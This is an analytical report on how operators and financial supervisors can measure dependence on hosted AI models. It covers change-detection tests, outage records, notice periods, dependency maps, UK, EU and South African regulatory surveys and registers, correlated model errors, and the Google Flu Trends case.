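*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* presents a cheaper test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and tracks the probabilities that some providers return for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but their averages stay steady until something about the model or its servers changes. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them.

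*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model from its replies alone. At a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness, a model picks its most likely token and usually gives the same reply every time. For a few prompts, though, two tokens are almost equally likely, and tiny numerical differences between servers decide which one appears. Even a slight change to the model breaks this near-tie, and one of the two replies stops appearing. To find such prompts, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one reply.

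The table compares four methods on small artificial changes, such as a few steps of extra training. Costs are for a year of hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| What the test compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Text of replies (model equality test) | 0.67 | $146 |
| Probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Replies to nearly tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

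The last row comes from a later experiment with nine models instead of five, so its figures are only roughly comparable. The model equality test does worse here than in the original study because these changes are much smaller, and a method's hit rate always depends on the size of the changes used to test it.

With hourly checks, a false alarm rate of 1% would give about 88 false alarms a year, while the average endpoint may change only once or twice. A check that sends only a few requests can have a much higher rate. If an operator sends a prompt three times and two replies are equally likely, the chance of getting the same reply each time is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, even if the endpoint hasn't changed. With five such prompts, the chance that every prompt gives the same reply all three times is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

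Researchers therefore demand much stronger evidence before they count a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* counted one only if the signal exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. Chauvin and colleagues required a shift to last at least four days. Both rules reduce false alarms, but the first misses small changes and the second delays the warning by four days.

Another solution is to accumulate evidence over successive checks. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and declares a change once the combined evidence passes a fixed limit. In tests on a self-hosted model, it detected a new model version, quantization and a change of serving software at the next check. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to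 detect, or more than two days at one check every three hours. Most of the team work for the company that runs the monitor, and the paper gives no false alarm rate.

A test that sends few requests can miss a fault that affects only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults at Anthropic in 2025 that, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model. Three requests sent to that model at the peak would have had a 41% chance of including an affected one.

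### How often hosted models change

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation (one endpoint watched for a year is one endpoint-year), or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Rates varied widely between providers. Fireworks had nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, or 2.2 a year, and OpenAI had none in 6.9. Endpoints that changed at random an average of 0.4 times a year would have about a 6% chance of showing no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, so OpenAI's result does not prove that its service is stable.

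Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts an open-weight model can change how it runs the model, even though anyone can download the original, so the hosted version may be less stable than an operator expects.

Chauvin and colleagues found a higher rate, with eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. They chose from among the cheapest endpoints for each model and provider, which may change more often than others. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only eight events, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to almost five per endpoint per year.

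Few of these changes have been independently confirmed. Of the four providers contacted about the 37 suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, although one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. One of the eight later changes matches a public notice that Together AI began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model in January 2026. In December 2025, the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

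Some endpoints change so often that counting the changes is of little use. In November 2025, nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model at DeepInfra detected a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, detected none. Routing requests to a mixture of different servers could produce this pattern. The choice of host can therefore matter as much to an operator as the choice of model.

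### Changed replies and worse replies

None of these tests shows whether a change did harm. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints' replies with the difference in the endpoints' accuracy on programming tasks, and found that one explained only about 39% of the variation in the other. Two endpoints can give very different replies and still be equally accurate.

Successive updates to the same family of models can also raise quality and then lower it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used hosted models to grade essays and measured how well their scores agreed with reference scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose by 0.025 to 0.059 when Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by 0.090 to 0.128 with Sonnet 4.6. An operator who had seen only the first update might have accepted the second without testing it.

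*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably predicts, for every update, which individual answers will get worse. The operator therefore has to test each new version on the tasks it uses the model for. Chishti and colleagues propose having software run these tests automatically and, if a version fails, block it until someone has reviewed it. This works when the operator can choose whether to adopt an update. After a silent change, the new model is already answering customers, so the operator can only switch to a fallback.

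A cheap detector can show when an expensive test is worth running. The insurance firm could check its hosted model every hour for a few dollars a year, and run 200 settled claims through the assistant only when the detector finds a change. If another hosted model grades the results, the firm also has to check whether the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a small number of human judgements to work out whether the system or its grader has drifted. If only the grader has become stricter, for example, its scores fall while human scores for the same answers stay the same.

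Providers' terms of service may be another obstacle to outside tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or prohibit competitive uses in ways that could discourage such tests.

### Testing tools and web pages

Fixed requests also work for tools and data feeds, and some of these requests have answers that should not change. The insurance firm could ask its weather feed every morning for the highest wind speed in one postcode on a particular day last year. If the answer changes from 90 to 56, the supplier has probably switched from kilometres to miles per hour. If it changes from 90 to 91, the supplier may have corrected an old record, which is harmless. The firm needs only one reply to detect such a change, whereas with a hosted model it would need many replies and a statistical test.

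Web pages change more often and mostly for harmless reasons, so comparing whole pages would produce many false alarms. The firm can instead compare just the passage the assistant uses, such as a table of repair prices. It should also check that an expected phrase is still there, because a site that starts blocking automated visitors may return a login page with a success code.

### Outages

Outages are easier to study than silent changes because providers publish them on status pages. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers these records for eight services run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, up to August 2024. The figures below are for the two services that software developers use.

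| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Median time between incidents | 2.0 days | 2.1 days |
| Mean time between incidents | 5.6 days | 5.2 days |
| Median time to resolve | 1.2 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Mean time to resolve | 2.6 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Availability, partial outages counted at 30% | 99.82% | 99.92% |
| Availability, partial outages counted in full | 99.58% | 99.72% |

The last row is a calculation from the recorded outage minutes. Chu and colleagues follow OpenAI's practice of counting a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes because it affects only some customers, but an affected customer loses the whole minute. OpenAI's API was down for about three hours a month if partial outages are counted in full, compared with 1.3 hours under OpenAI's weighting.

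Incidents come in clusters, which is why the median time between them is so much shorter than the mean. Within each provider, months with many incidents also tended to follow one another, and for OpenAI this link lasted up to three months. An operator could therefore treat a bad month as a mild warning about the next. But part of the link may reflect a steady rise in incidents over the years, which would produce the same pattern. Chu and colleagues did not test how well one month's count predicts the next.

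OpenAI resolved 74% of its incidents within three hours and 92% within ten, while Anthropic resolved 83% and 91%. But 6% of OpenAI's incidents and 8% of Anthropic's lasted more than a day. Extending a fallback from ten hours to 24 would therefore raise the share of incidents it covers by less than two percentage points. An operator who can already manage for ten hours would probably gain more from a second supplier.

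These times probably overstate how long customers were without service, because they run until the provider declares the incident resolved. Depending on the service, providers spent between 44% and 83% of that time checking that a repair had worked.

The official record of an incident can also give a start time that is too late. On 10 April 2024, user complaints about ChatGPT on the website Downdetector began to rise at about 17:30. OpenAI recorded the start of its investigation at 17:56 and the end of the incident at 20:56. An operator watching only the status page would have learned of the problem about 26 minutes later than one watching the complaints, and later still than one watching its own error rate.

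A backup from the same provider would often have failed too. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had an outage on 96% of the days when Anthropic's API had one. OpenAI's services were better separated, and its API had an outage on 49% of the days when ChatGPT did.

Chu and colleagues report no correlation between providers' outages and conclude that one provider can back up another. The API data support this, since OpenAI's API had an outage on only one of the 25 days when Anthropic's did. The chatbot data are less clear, because ChatGPT had outages on 11% of all days but on 7 of the 29 days (24%) when Claude did. If their outages were independent, seven or more shared days would occur about 4% of the time. But both chatbots fail more often on weekdays, which could explain the overlap even if they share no equipment.

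All of these records are more than two years old. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports a newer count by the analytics company Ookla, based on complaints to Downdetector in the United States. Ookla counted the days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. Four large AI applications had six such days in total in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. The rise is too large to dismiss, but it does not show that the services became eight times less reliable. If Claude had many more users in 2026, the same fault would have produced more complaints, and more days would have exceeded a threshold based partly on quieter months.

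Status pages and complaints do not record silent changes well. *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, August 2026) proposed common terms for incidents in which a model misbehaves without returning an error. Its proposed time intervals start when information about the problem reaches someone responsible, so a provider could report a two-hour incident even if the fault had already gone unnoticed for three weeks.

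### What an outage reveals about reliance

An outage is an unplanned test of what happens when an input is removed. If activity falls whenever a service is down, but not at the same times on other days, the people or systems behind that activity probably rely on the service.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on the service. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% lower than average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. Outages suit this test because a fault on OpenAI's servers has no obvious connection with news about any particular company. Simply comparing investors who use ChatGPT with those who don't would be less reliable, since the two groups may trade differently anyway.

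*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared five-minute periods and found that trading by private investors fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no significant effect. Researchers cited in WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, private investors' trades began to follow the sentiment that an AI model would read from the available information, and that this link weakened during outages.

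The 6% does not measure the share of investors who use ChatGPT, because some users would have switched to another AI service and others would have traded anyway with less information. Some may have waited an hour and then made the same trade. Lower volume also does not mean worse decisions. In 2023, people had used ChatGPT for less than a year, so the figure is weak evidence about reliance today.

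In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao used the fall in volume during outages to estimate how much the trading in each company's shares depended on AI. An operator can use the same method to compare its own departments or types of case. Suppose the insurance firm normally settles 100 claims an hour, 50 motor and 50 property, but only 40 during outages of its hosted model. If 5 of those 40 are motor claims and 35 are property claims, settling motor claims depends far more on the model.

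The firm should compare each outage with the same hour and weekday in other weeks, because providers' incidents peak during working hours. It also has to keep tracking the numbers after the service returns, to see whether claims were lost or only delayed. Short outages are a poor guide to long ones, because staff who can clear a two-hour backlog by working late may not be able to clear a two-week backlog.

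### Withdrawal and notice

A provider can withdraw a service without switching it off. During the work for *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider restricted access to Sonnet 4 for some accounts, including the researchers' own. The researchers detected this within hours by sending fixed prompts at a temperature of zero. In September 2025, OpenAI stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter. Most customers would not have noticed, but the change blocked the one-token requests that researchers were using to monitor those models. A provider can also withdraw a model by redirecting requests, as Together AI did, which produces no error.

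Lists of available services can also be misleading. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that 710 of the 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter gave a proper reply when each was sent one request. Many of the other 13% had only reached a temporary limit on requests, but an operator should still test a backup before relying on it.

For an announced shutdown, the cover ratio is roughly the notice period divided by the time needed to replace the service. Facchini found stated notice periods from none to six months, which give the following ratios.

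| Notice | Replacement takes 60 days | Replacement takes 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 92 days | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI gave about 92 days' notice before withdrawing gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, although its policy promised six months. A firm that needs 60 days to replace the model could still do so in time, but one that needs 120 days would be about 28 days short, even though the promised notice would have left it time to spare.

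A firm should recalculate the ratio of days left to days of work remaining as the deadline approaches. Suppose the announcement gives 92 days' notice, the replacement takes 60 days, and nobody reads the announcement for the first 40. The ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.9 before work begins. If the same engineers have to replace several models, the firm should add up the work for all of them.

### Indicators an operator can calculate

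Four numbers for each supplier follow from these measurements.

| Indicator | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change rate | Detected changes divided by endpoint-years of observation | 37 / 42.8 = 0.86 a year |
| Failure rate | Incidents divided by months of observation | One every 5.6 days is about 5.4 a month |
| Recovery time | The time within which the supplier resolves 90% of incidents | Less than ten hours for OpenAI |
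| Notice ratio | Notice period divided by replacement time | 92 / 60 = 1.5 |

The change rate and the failure rate should be measured separately, because a supplier can do well on one and badly on the other. OpenAI's endpoints showed no detected changes in 2025, but its API had averaged more than five incidents a month in the earlier status records. A high percentile of recovery time is more useful than the mean, because the operator needs to know how long its fallback has to last.

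A single operator will usually see too few changes to estimate how often a service changes. If it watches one endpoint for a year and sees no change, the true rate could still be as high as three a year. It can start with published rates for the same supplier and adjust them as its own records grow. Failure rates can be estimated sooner, because a service with five incidents a month has about 60 in a year.

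These indicators are still largely untested as predictors of trouble, because the studies of silent changes lasted months at most and none followed the customers' systems. The notice ratio has a firmer basis. Once a supplier has set a shutdown date, a ratio below 1 means the replacement will be late unless the operator speeds up the work or gets an extension.

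## Surveys, registers and dependency maps

Measurements of a supplier help an operator only if the operator knows its system depends on that supplier. It may not know, because the companies it pays have their own suppliers. A dependency map traces each use of AI back through these suppliers.

### Building a dependency map

Suppose an insurance firm screens every claim for fraud before paying it. The firm rents screening software from a vendor called Alder and pays a second vendor, Birch, to take over if Alder fails.

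The map should start with the firm's uses of AI, because a list of suppliers doesn't show what would stop if one of them left. The firm marks as critical any use it can't manage without for long. Fraud screening is critical because payments can't go through until it is done. A tool that drafts marketing emails is not critical, so the firm can map it later.

The firm then traces each critical use to the model, data, tools and cloud servers it needs, and asks each vendor to do the same for its product. Alder replies that its software sends claims to a hosted model, which runs on a cloud company's servers. Birch names the same hosted model. The firm has no contract with the model's provider or the cloud company, so neither appears in its accounts.

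For each input, the firm records who controls it, what contract applies, what could replace it and how long that would take.

| Input | Controlled by | Contract with the firm | Replacement | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's software | Alder | 90 days' notice | Birch's software | 1 day |
| Birch's software | Birch | 30 days' notice | A new vendor | 60 days |
| Hosted model | Model provider | None | A different model | 45 days |
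| Cloud servers | Cloud company | None | Another cloud company | 20 days |
| Claims records | The firm | Not needed | Stored copy | 2 hours |

The hosted model has only one row because the firm has merged Alder's entry with Birch's. The firm should also group inputs that belong to the same company.

The map must also show whether a use needs all of its inputs or any one of them. Screening needs either Alder or Birch, but both vendors need the hosted model. To find the inputs whose loss would stop screening, the firm deletes each input in turn from the map and checks whether a complete route remains. The route through Birch still works without Alder, but neither route works without the hosted model. Losing the cloud servers or the claims records would also stop screening, although the firm can restore the records in two hours.

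Suppose staff can screen claims by hand for three days. Switching from Alder to Birch takes one day, so the cover ratio for losing Alder is 3. If the provider withdraws the hosted model without notice, both vendors need 45 days to adapt their software to another model. The cover ratio is then 3/45, or 0.07, and the firm has no acceptable screening for 42 days. Paying Birch to support a second model before this happens would protect the firm better than hiring a third vendor that uses the same model.

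A vendor may refuse to name its model, or switch models after the firm has drawn the map. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of this forum of firms and officials discussed how little control firms have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. A contract can require the vendor to name its main suppliers and report any change. Without such a clause, the firm can look for indirect evidence. If Alder and Birch repeatedly go down at the same time, they probably share a supplier.

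The firm also has to decide how far back to trace its dependencies. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, divides the supply chain of generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. Screening stops at once if the cloud servers fail, but if a chip maker fails, the existing servers keep running, and customers may notice only months later, when extra capacity becomes scarce or expensive. A firm worried about sudden failure can therefore stop tracing at the cloud company, while a supervisor worried about the whole sector has reason to go further.

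### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, and an AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets. An entry for a model can give its name, version, developer, licence, training data and a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

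Such lists make tracing much easier. If Alder and Birch each supplied one that named its hosted model, the firm could compare the lists and find the overlap. If researchers later discovered a flaw in that model, the firm could search its lists for the products that used it.

A bill of materials leaves out most of what the firm needs to judge fragility. It doesn't show how much performance would fall without a component, how much notice the supplier must give or how long a replacement would take. It also describes the product as it was when someone wrote the list. The firm can use the hash to detect any later change to a model stored on its own machines. But it never receives the file of a hosted model, so it can't calculate a hash, and the provider can change the model without changing its name. The list also wouldn't show that a weather feed had switched to miles per hour.

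### Direct measures and proxies

A financial supervisor has the same mapping problem as the insurance firm, but for hundreds or thousands of firms. In its October 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board suggests indicators that authorities could collect on criticality, concentration and substitutability. It distinguishes direct indicators, which measure these properties themselves, from proxies, which authorities can use when direct data is hard to get. The Board does not sort its detailed list of supplier indicators this way, but its definitions suggest the following division.

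| | Direct measures | Proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; the number of critical AI applications from outside suppliers; AI services in banks' maps of their critical operations | The share of all AI applications that third parties implement |
| Concentration | The number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers | Providers' market shares |
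| Substitutability | Estimates of the cost and time needed to switch | The number of competing providers; the price and performance of widely used services |

The proxies are easier to collect, and some come from public sources. For example, an authority can read the price and performance of language models from public leaderboards. But two models with the same score may not be interchangeable for a bank that has spent a year building software around one of them. The number of competitors has the same weakness, because even ten rival models are little help to a firm that needs six months to adopt any of them.

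The direct measures depend on firms' judgement. A firm's estimate that switching takes 30 days is a guess until it has tried to switch. Criticality is harder to judge, because it depends on how the AI service fits into the firm's work and changes over time. A bank might reasonably rate a translation tool as unimportant, then fail to revise the rating when staff begin to use the tool to read sanctions notices. Where authorities measure criticality, they tend to rely on firms' ratings. If one bank calls 5 of its 50 AI services critical and another calls 25 of 50 critical, the second may be more dependent on AI or may use a broader definition.

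The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on how widely firms use AI, usually through voluntary surveys. Only a few appeared to focus on criticality, and the Board found little evidence that any authority examined substitutability in depth. Authorities often had some information about AI suppliers in their outsourcing records, but found it hard to separate AI from other outsourced services.

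Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. An annual survey can show that reliance on a few suppliers is growing, but it is too infrequent to warn of a particular failure. If a provider announces a shutdown with 92 days' notice just after one survey, the model will be gone about nine months before the next. The US Census Bureau publishes a business survey every two weeks, but its AI questions cover only whether a firm uses AI to produce goods and services or plans to within six months.

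### The UK surveys

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have run some of the most detailed public surveys of AI suppliers. The 2022 and 2024 figures below come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and the Financial Stability Board. The 2024 figures also draw on a law firm's summary, CMS's *BoE/FCA*. The figures for the latest survey, published in October 2026, come from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

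| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses or systems that third parties implement | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Top three cloud providers' share | Not given | 73% | 79% |
| Top three model providers' share | 18% | 44% | 54% |

Dependence on outside suppliers has probably grown, but by how much is uncertain. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions both changed between the last two surveys. Only 105 of the 196 firms that took part in 2026 answered the full survey. The 2024 survey counted uses of AI, while the 2026 figures refer to AI systems, and the latest model figure covers only providers that offer their models through an API.

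A few large firms also strongly influence the averages. The top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems in 2026. A rise of 14 percentage points in the third-party share at those ten firms, with no change at any other firm, would have been enough to produce the whole 6-point increase in the overall share since 2024.

The figures for important systems are more worrying. Third parties implemented 39% of all systems but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material. A third-party system was therefore about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to have that rating:

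(0.53 / 0.39) / (0.47 / 0.61) = 1.8

The third-party share also leaves out some dependence on outside models. In 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of systems. Even if every third-party system used generative AI, at least 17% of all systems would be generative ones that firms counted as their own. This may be partly because, as the Financial Stability Board describes, some firms classify a supplier's model as internally developed once they have modified it. Such a model is not an external input if the firm runs it on its own machines, but a hosted model that the firm's own software calls is one. The survey's third-party share does not separate these cases.

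Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested exit plans, according to Lewis Silkin. As an indicator, an operator can track the share of its critical suppliers for which it has tested an exit plan in the past year.

Firms also knew much less about their suppliers' systems than about their own. For in-house systems, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. A contract may entitle a firm to compensation if a system changes without notice, but the firm still needs another way to detect the change. Ongoing monitoring was also less common than checks before deployment, so many firms may be relying on what a vendor told them when they bought the system.

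### Registers and critical providers

Unlike a survey, which usually collects totals, a register lists individual contracts. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology. In the official template, firms record which business function each service supports, how hard the service would be to replace, and whether they have an exit plan. For services that support critical or important functions, they must also list key subcontractors.

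If Alder and Birch had customers throughout the EU, a supervisor could combine those customers' registers and find that both vendors depend on the same model provider. A customer could not learn from its own register how many other firms share that dependence.

A register of contracts misses inputs that have no contract. The freight assistant in the first example reads customs rules from a government website. The operator has no contract with the port authority that runs the site, but a change to the site could still make the assistant give wrong answers. The operator therefore needs a map of what its software contacts, which it can check against network logs.

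The EU's financial supervisory authorities use the registers to decide which technology companies are critical to the sector as a whole. Their first list, published in November 2025, included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect the companies on the list and issue recommendations to them.

The UK has a similar system, the Critical Third Parties Regime, but was slower to use it. In April 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The first designations, on 10 July, covered Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle, according to *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* by techUK, a trade association for technology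 companies. A government-commissioned plan has since called for an assessment of "critical AI and cloud providers". techUK thinks this could eventually include the developers of the most capable models.

Designation shows how much damage a provider's failure could do, not how likely the failure is. A cloud company can remain designated for years without a serious outage. For early warning, supervisors would also need the provider's record of incidents and changes, and its customers' cover ratios.

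In October 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, what limits they placed on AI agents and how they could shut autonomous systems down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Euro-zone supervisors were asking banks to map their own and their suppliers' use of AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some banks still had significant gaps. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the US regulators declined to comment.

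Asking a bank to show that its systems can restart is more informative than asking only for a map. The bank can draw a map from contracts and interviews, but to restart a system in the right order, it must know which parts depend on which others. A trial restart would expose any dependency missing from the map.

Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal commentary on guidance that the FCA published in October, similarly recommends that UK firms map both their own use of AI and their exposure through suppliers that depend on it. Exposure through suppliers is easy to overlook. For example, a firm that hires a call centre may not think of it as an AI supplier, even if the call centre's staff take their answers from a hosted model.

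According to Head Topics' *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance*, South Africa's central bank and financial regulators published a discussion paper on 1 December 2026. They ask what would happen if many institutions came to depend on the same vendor, model architecture or data pipeline, and whether existing outsourcing rules cover this risk. They suggest a new category of systemically important AI service providers, modelled on the one for banks whose failure could endanger the financial system. No rules have been made yet, and the consultation closes in February 2027.

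The regulators note that most South African institutions that use AI, apart from the largest banks, depend entirely on outside vendors for material functions. They suggest that smaller institutions may need tougher rather than lighter governance obligations, because they can't see how their models work. In a 2024 survey of about 2,080 institutions, only 30% of those that used AI had board-level oversight of it. Many small institutions would probably struggle to build a detailed dependency map alone, which is an argument for having vendors supply the information in a standard form.

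### Shared errors that supplier counts miss

Even a complete map can make two models look more independent than they are, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that wrong answers were systematically correlated across language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this correlation for more than 350 models.

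Kim and colleagues measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Each question had three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, the pairs agreed 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

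This limits what an operator can learn by comparing two models' answers. Suppose the insurance firm asks two models to choose one of four categories for each claim, and both are wrong on the same 5% of claims. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, comparing their answers won't reveal the errors on 3% of all claims. If each model chose among the wrong categories at random, the figure would be 1.7%.

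In the first dataset, choosing models from different companies did little to reduce matching errors. Two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60.2% of their shared errors, and coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by 13.5 points, to 73.7%. An operator who buys two of the best models from different companies may therefore get more similar mistakes than one who buys two average models from the same company. In the second dataset, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a basic architecture added 7.6, both more than the 5.0 points added by the same increase in accuracy.

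A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An operator who only counted suppliers would treat the models as independent. An operator who finds such a pair should ask both vendors what their products are built on.

Part of the agreement may come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will tend to choose the same correct answer, which will count as a shared mistake. That would also make the more accurate models look more alike than they are. This effect is unlikely to explain all of the agreement, since the average was far above chance, but the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to an operator's own tasks without checking them on those tasks.

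Shared errors also affect the search for a replacement. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades others, it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The bias was especially strong for models from the same provider or with the same architecture. If the insurance firm uses its current model to grade a cheaper backup, the backup will probably look better than it is. The firm should grade the backup against settled claims instead.

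When models share errors, a person who gets a wrong decision from one firm may get the same decision from others in the sector. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so errors don't explain the whole difference. But a supervisor who saw 20 employers using many different models could easily assume that an applicant had 20 independent chances.

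The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities count how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model or source of training data. Such a count would reveal dependence on a common supplier, but it would understate the risk that different models fail on the same cases. A supervisor could measure that risk by asking firms to run the same test cases through their systems and then comparing the wrong answers.

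### The case for large outside providers

A high share of outside suppliers does not necessarily indicate fragility, because a large provider may be more reliable than anything a firm could run itself. The Financial Stability Board notes that well-resourced providers can improve a firm's cyber and operational resilience. It adds that developing generative AI models takes so much money and expertise that a financial firm must often choose between a supplier's model and none at all. Spreading work over too many suppliers can also make a firm's systems too complex to manage.

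A firm and its supervisor can disagree about the same provider because moving to it can reduce each firm's downtime while increasing the time that many firms are down together. Suppose 20 insurers each run a model on their own servers, which are down 1% of the time, independently of the others. Each insurer loses 7.3 hours a month, but five or more are down together for only about four seconds a month. If they all move to a provider that is down 0.2% of the time, each loses only 1.5 hours a month, but all 20 are down together for that time.

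Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the insurers can manage without the system. If each can screen claims by hand for three days, a 90-minute outage does little harm, and the shared provider is the better choice even for the sector as a whole. If payments stop within minutes, 20 separate systems may be safer despite their greater total downtime.

The Board gives no figures comparing the reliability of outside and in-house AI systems, so a firm has to use its own records. OpenAI's API was down for about three hours a month in the status records described earlier. Switching to a similar service would reduce downtime for a firm whose own servers are down for seven hours a month, but increase it for one whose servers are down for one hour. Either firm would also give up control over when the model changes.

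## Case reports: what could be seen before inputs caused a failure

A dependency map shows which inputs could stop a system, but not what happens in the weeks before a failure. The best evidence for that comes from a few well-documented cases. The same questions apply to each: which input changed, who controlled it, what somebody could have measured beforehand, how much time that gave, who acted, and what the consequences were.

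### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the system's estimate was more than double that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014, *The Parable of Google Flu*). Google had built the system to predict the CDC's own reports, so the gap was an error rather than a difference in definition.

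Lazer and colleagues blame "big data hubris", the assumption that big data can replace conventional data rather than supplement it, and "algorithm dynamics", the continual changes in both the search engine and how people used it. For example, if a search engine starts suggesting flu-related searches to everyone who types "cough", flu searches rise even if flu cases don't. Google controlled both the search engine and the flu system, so strictly speaking only the searchers were external. The case shows that an input can change without warning even when the company that relies on it also owns it.

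The error was easy to measure because anyone could compare Google's estimates with the CDC's figures when those came out later. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely each week, and errors were independent from one week to the next, eight overestimates in a row would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. In practice, errors tend to persist, so such a run is weaker evidence than it would be if errors were independent, but persistence also makes the error easier to correct.

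Suppose the official figure arrives two weeks late. Two weeks ago the system estimated that 5.0% of visits were for flu, and the official figure for that week is 2.5%, half the estimate. Halving this week's estimate of 6.6% gives 3.3%. If the true figure is 3.0%, the corrected estimate is 10% too high, while the uncorrected one is 120% too high.

Lazer and colleagues found that continually recalibrating Google's estimates and combining them with the delayed CDC data worked substantially better than using either source alone. They concluded that the system could have "largely healed itself" and would probably have stayed out of the headlines. Each comparison with the CDC's figures came too late to prevent the error it revealed, but gave good warning of errors in the following weeks. Operators who receive correct answers late can use the same check if the error changes little during the delay.

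### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

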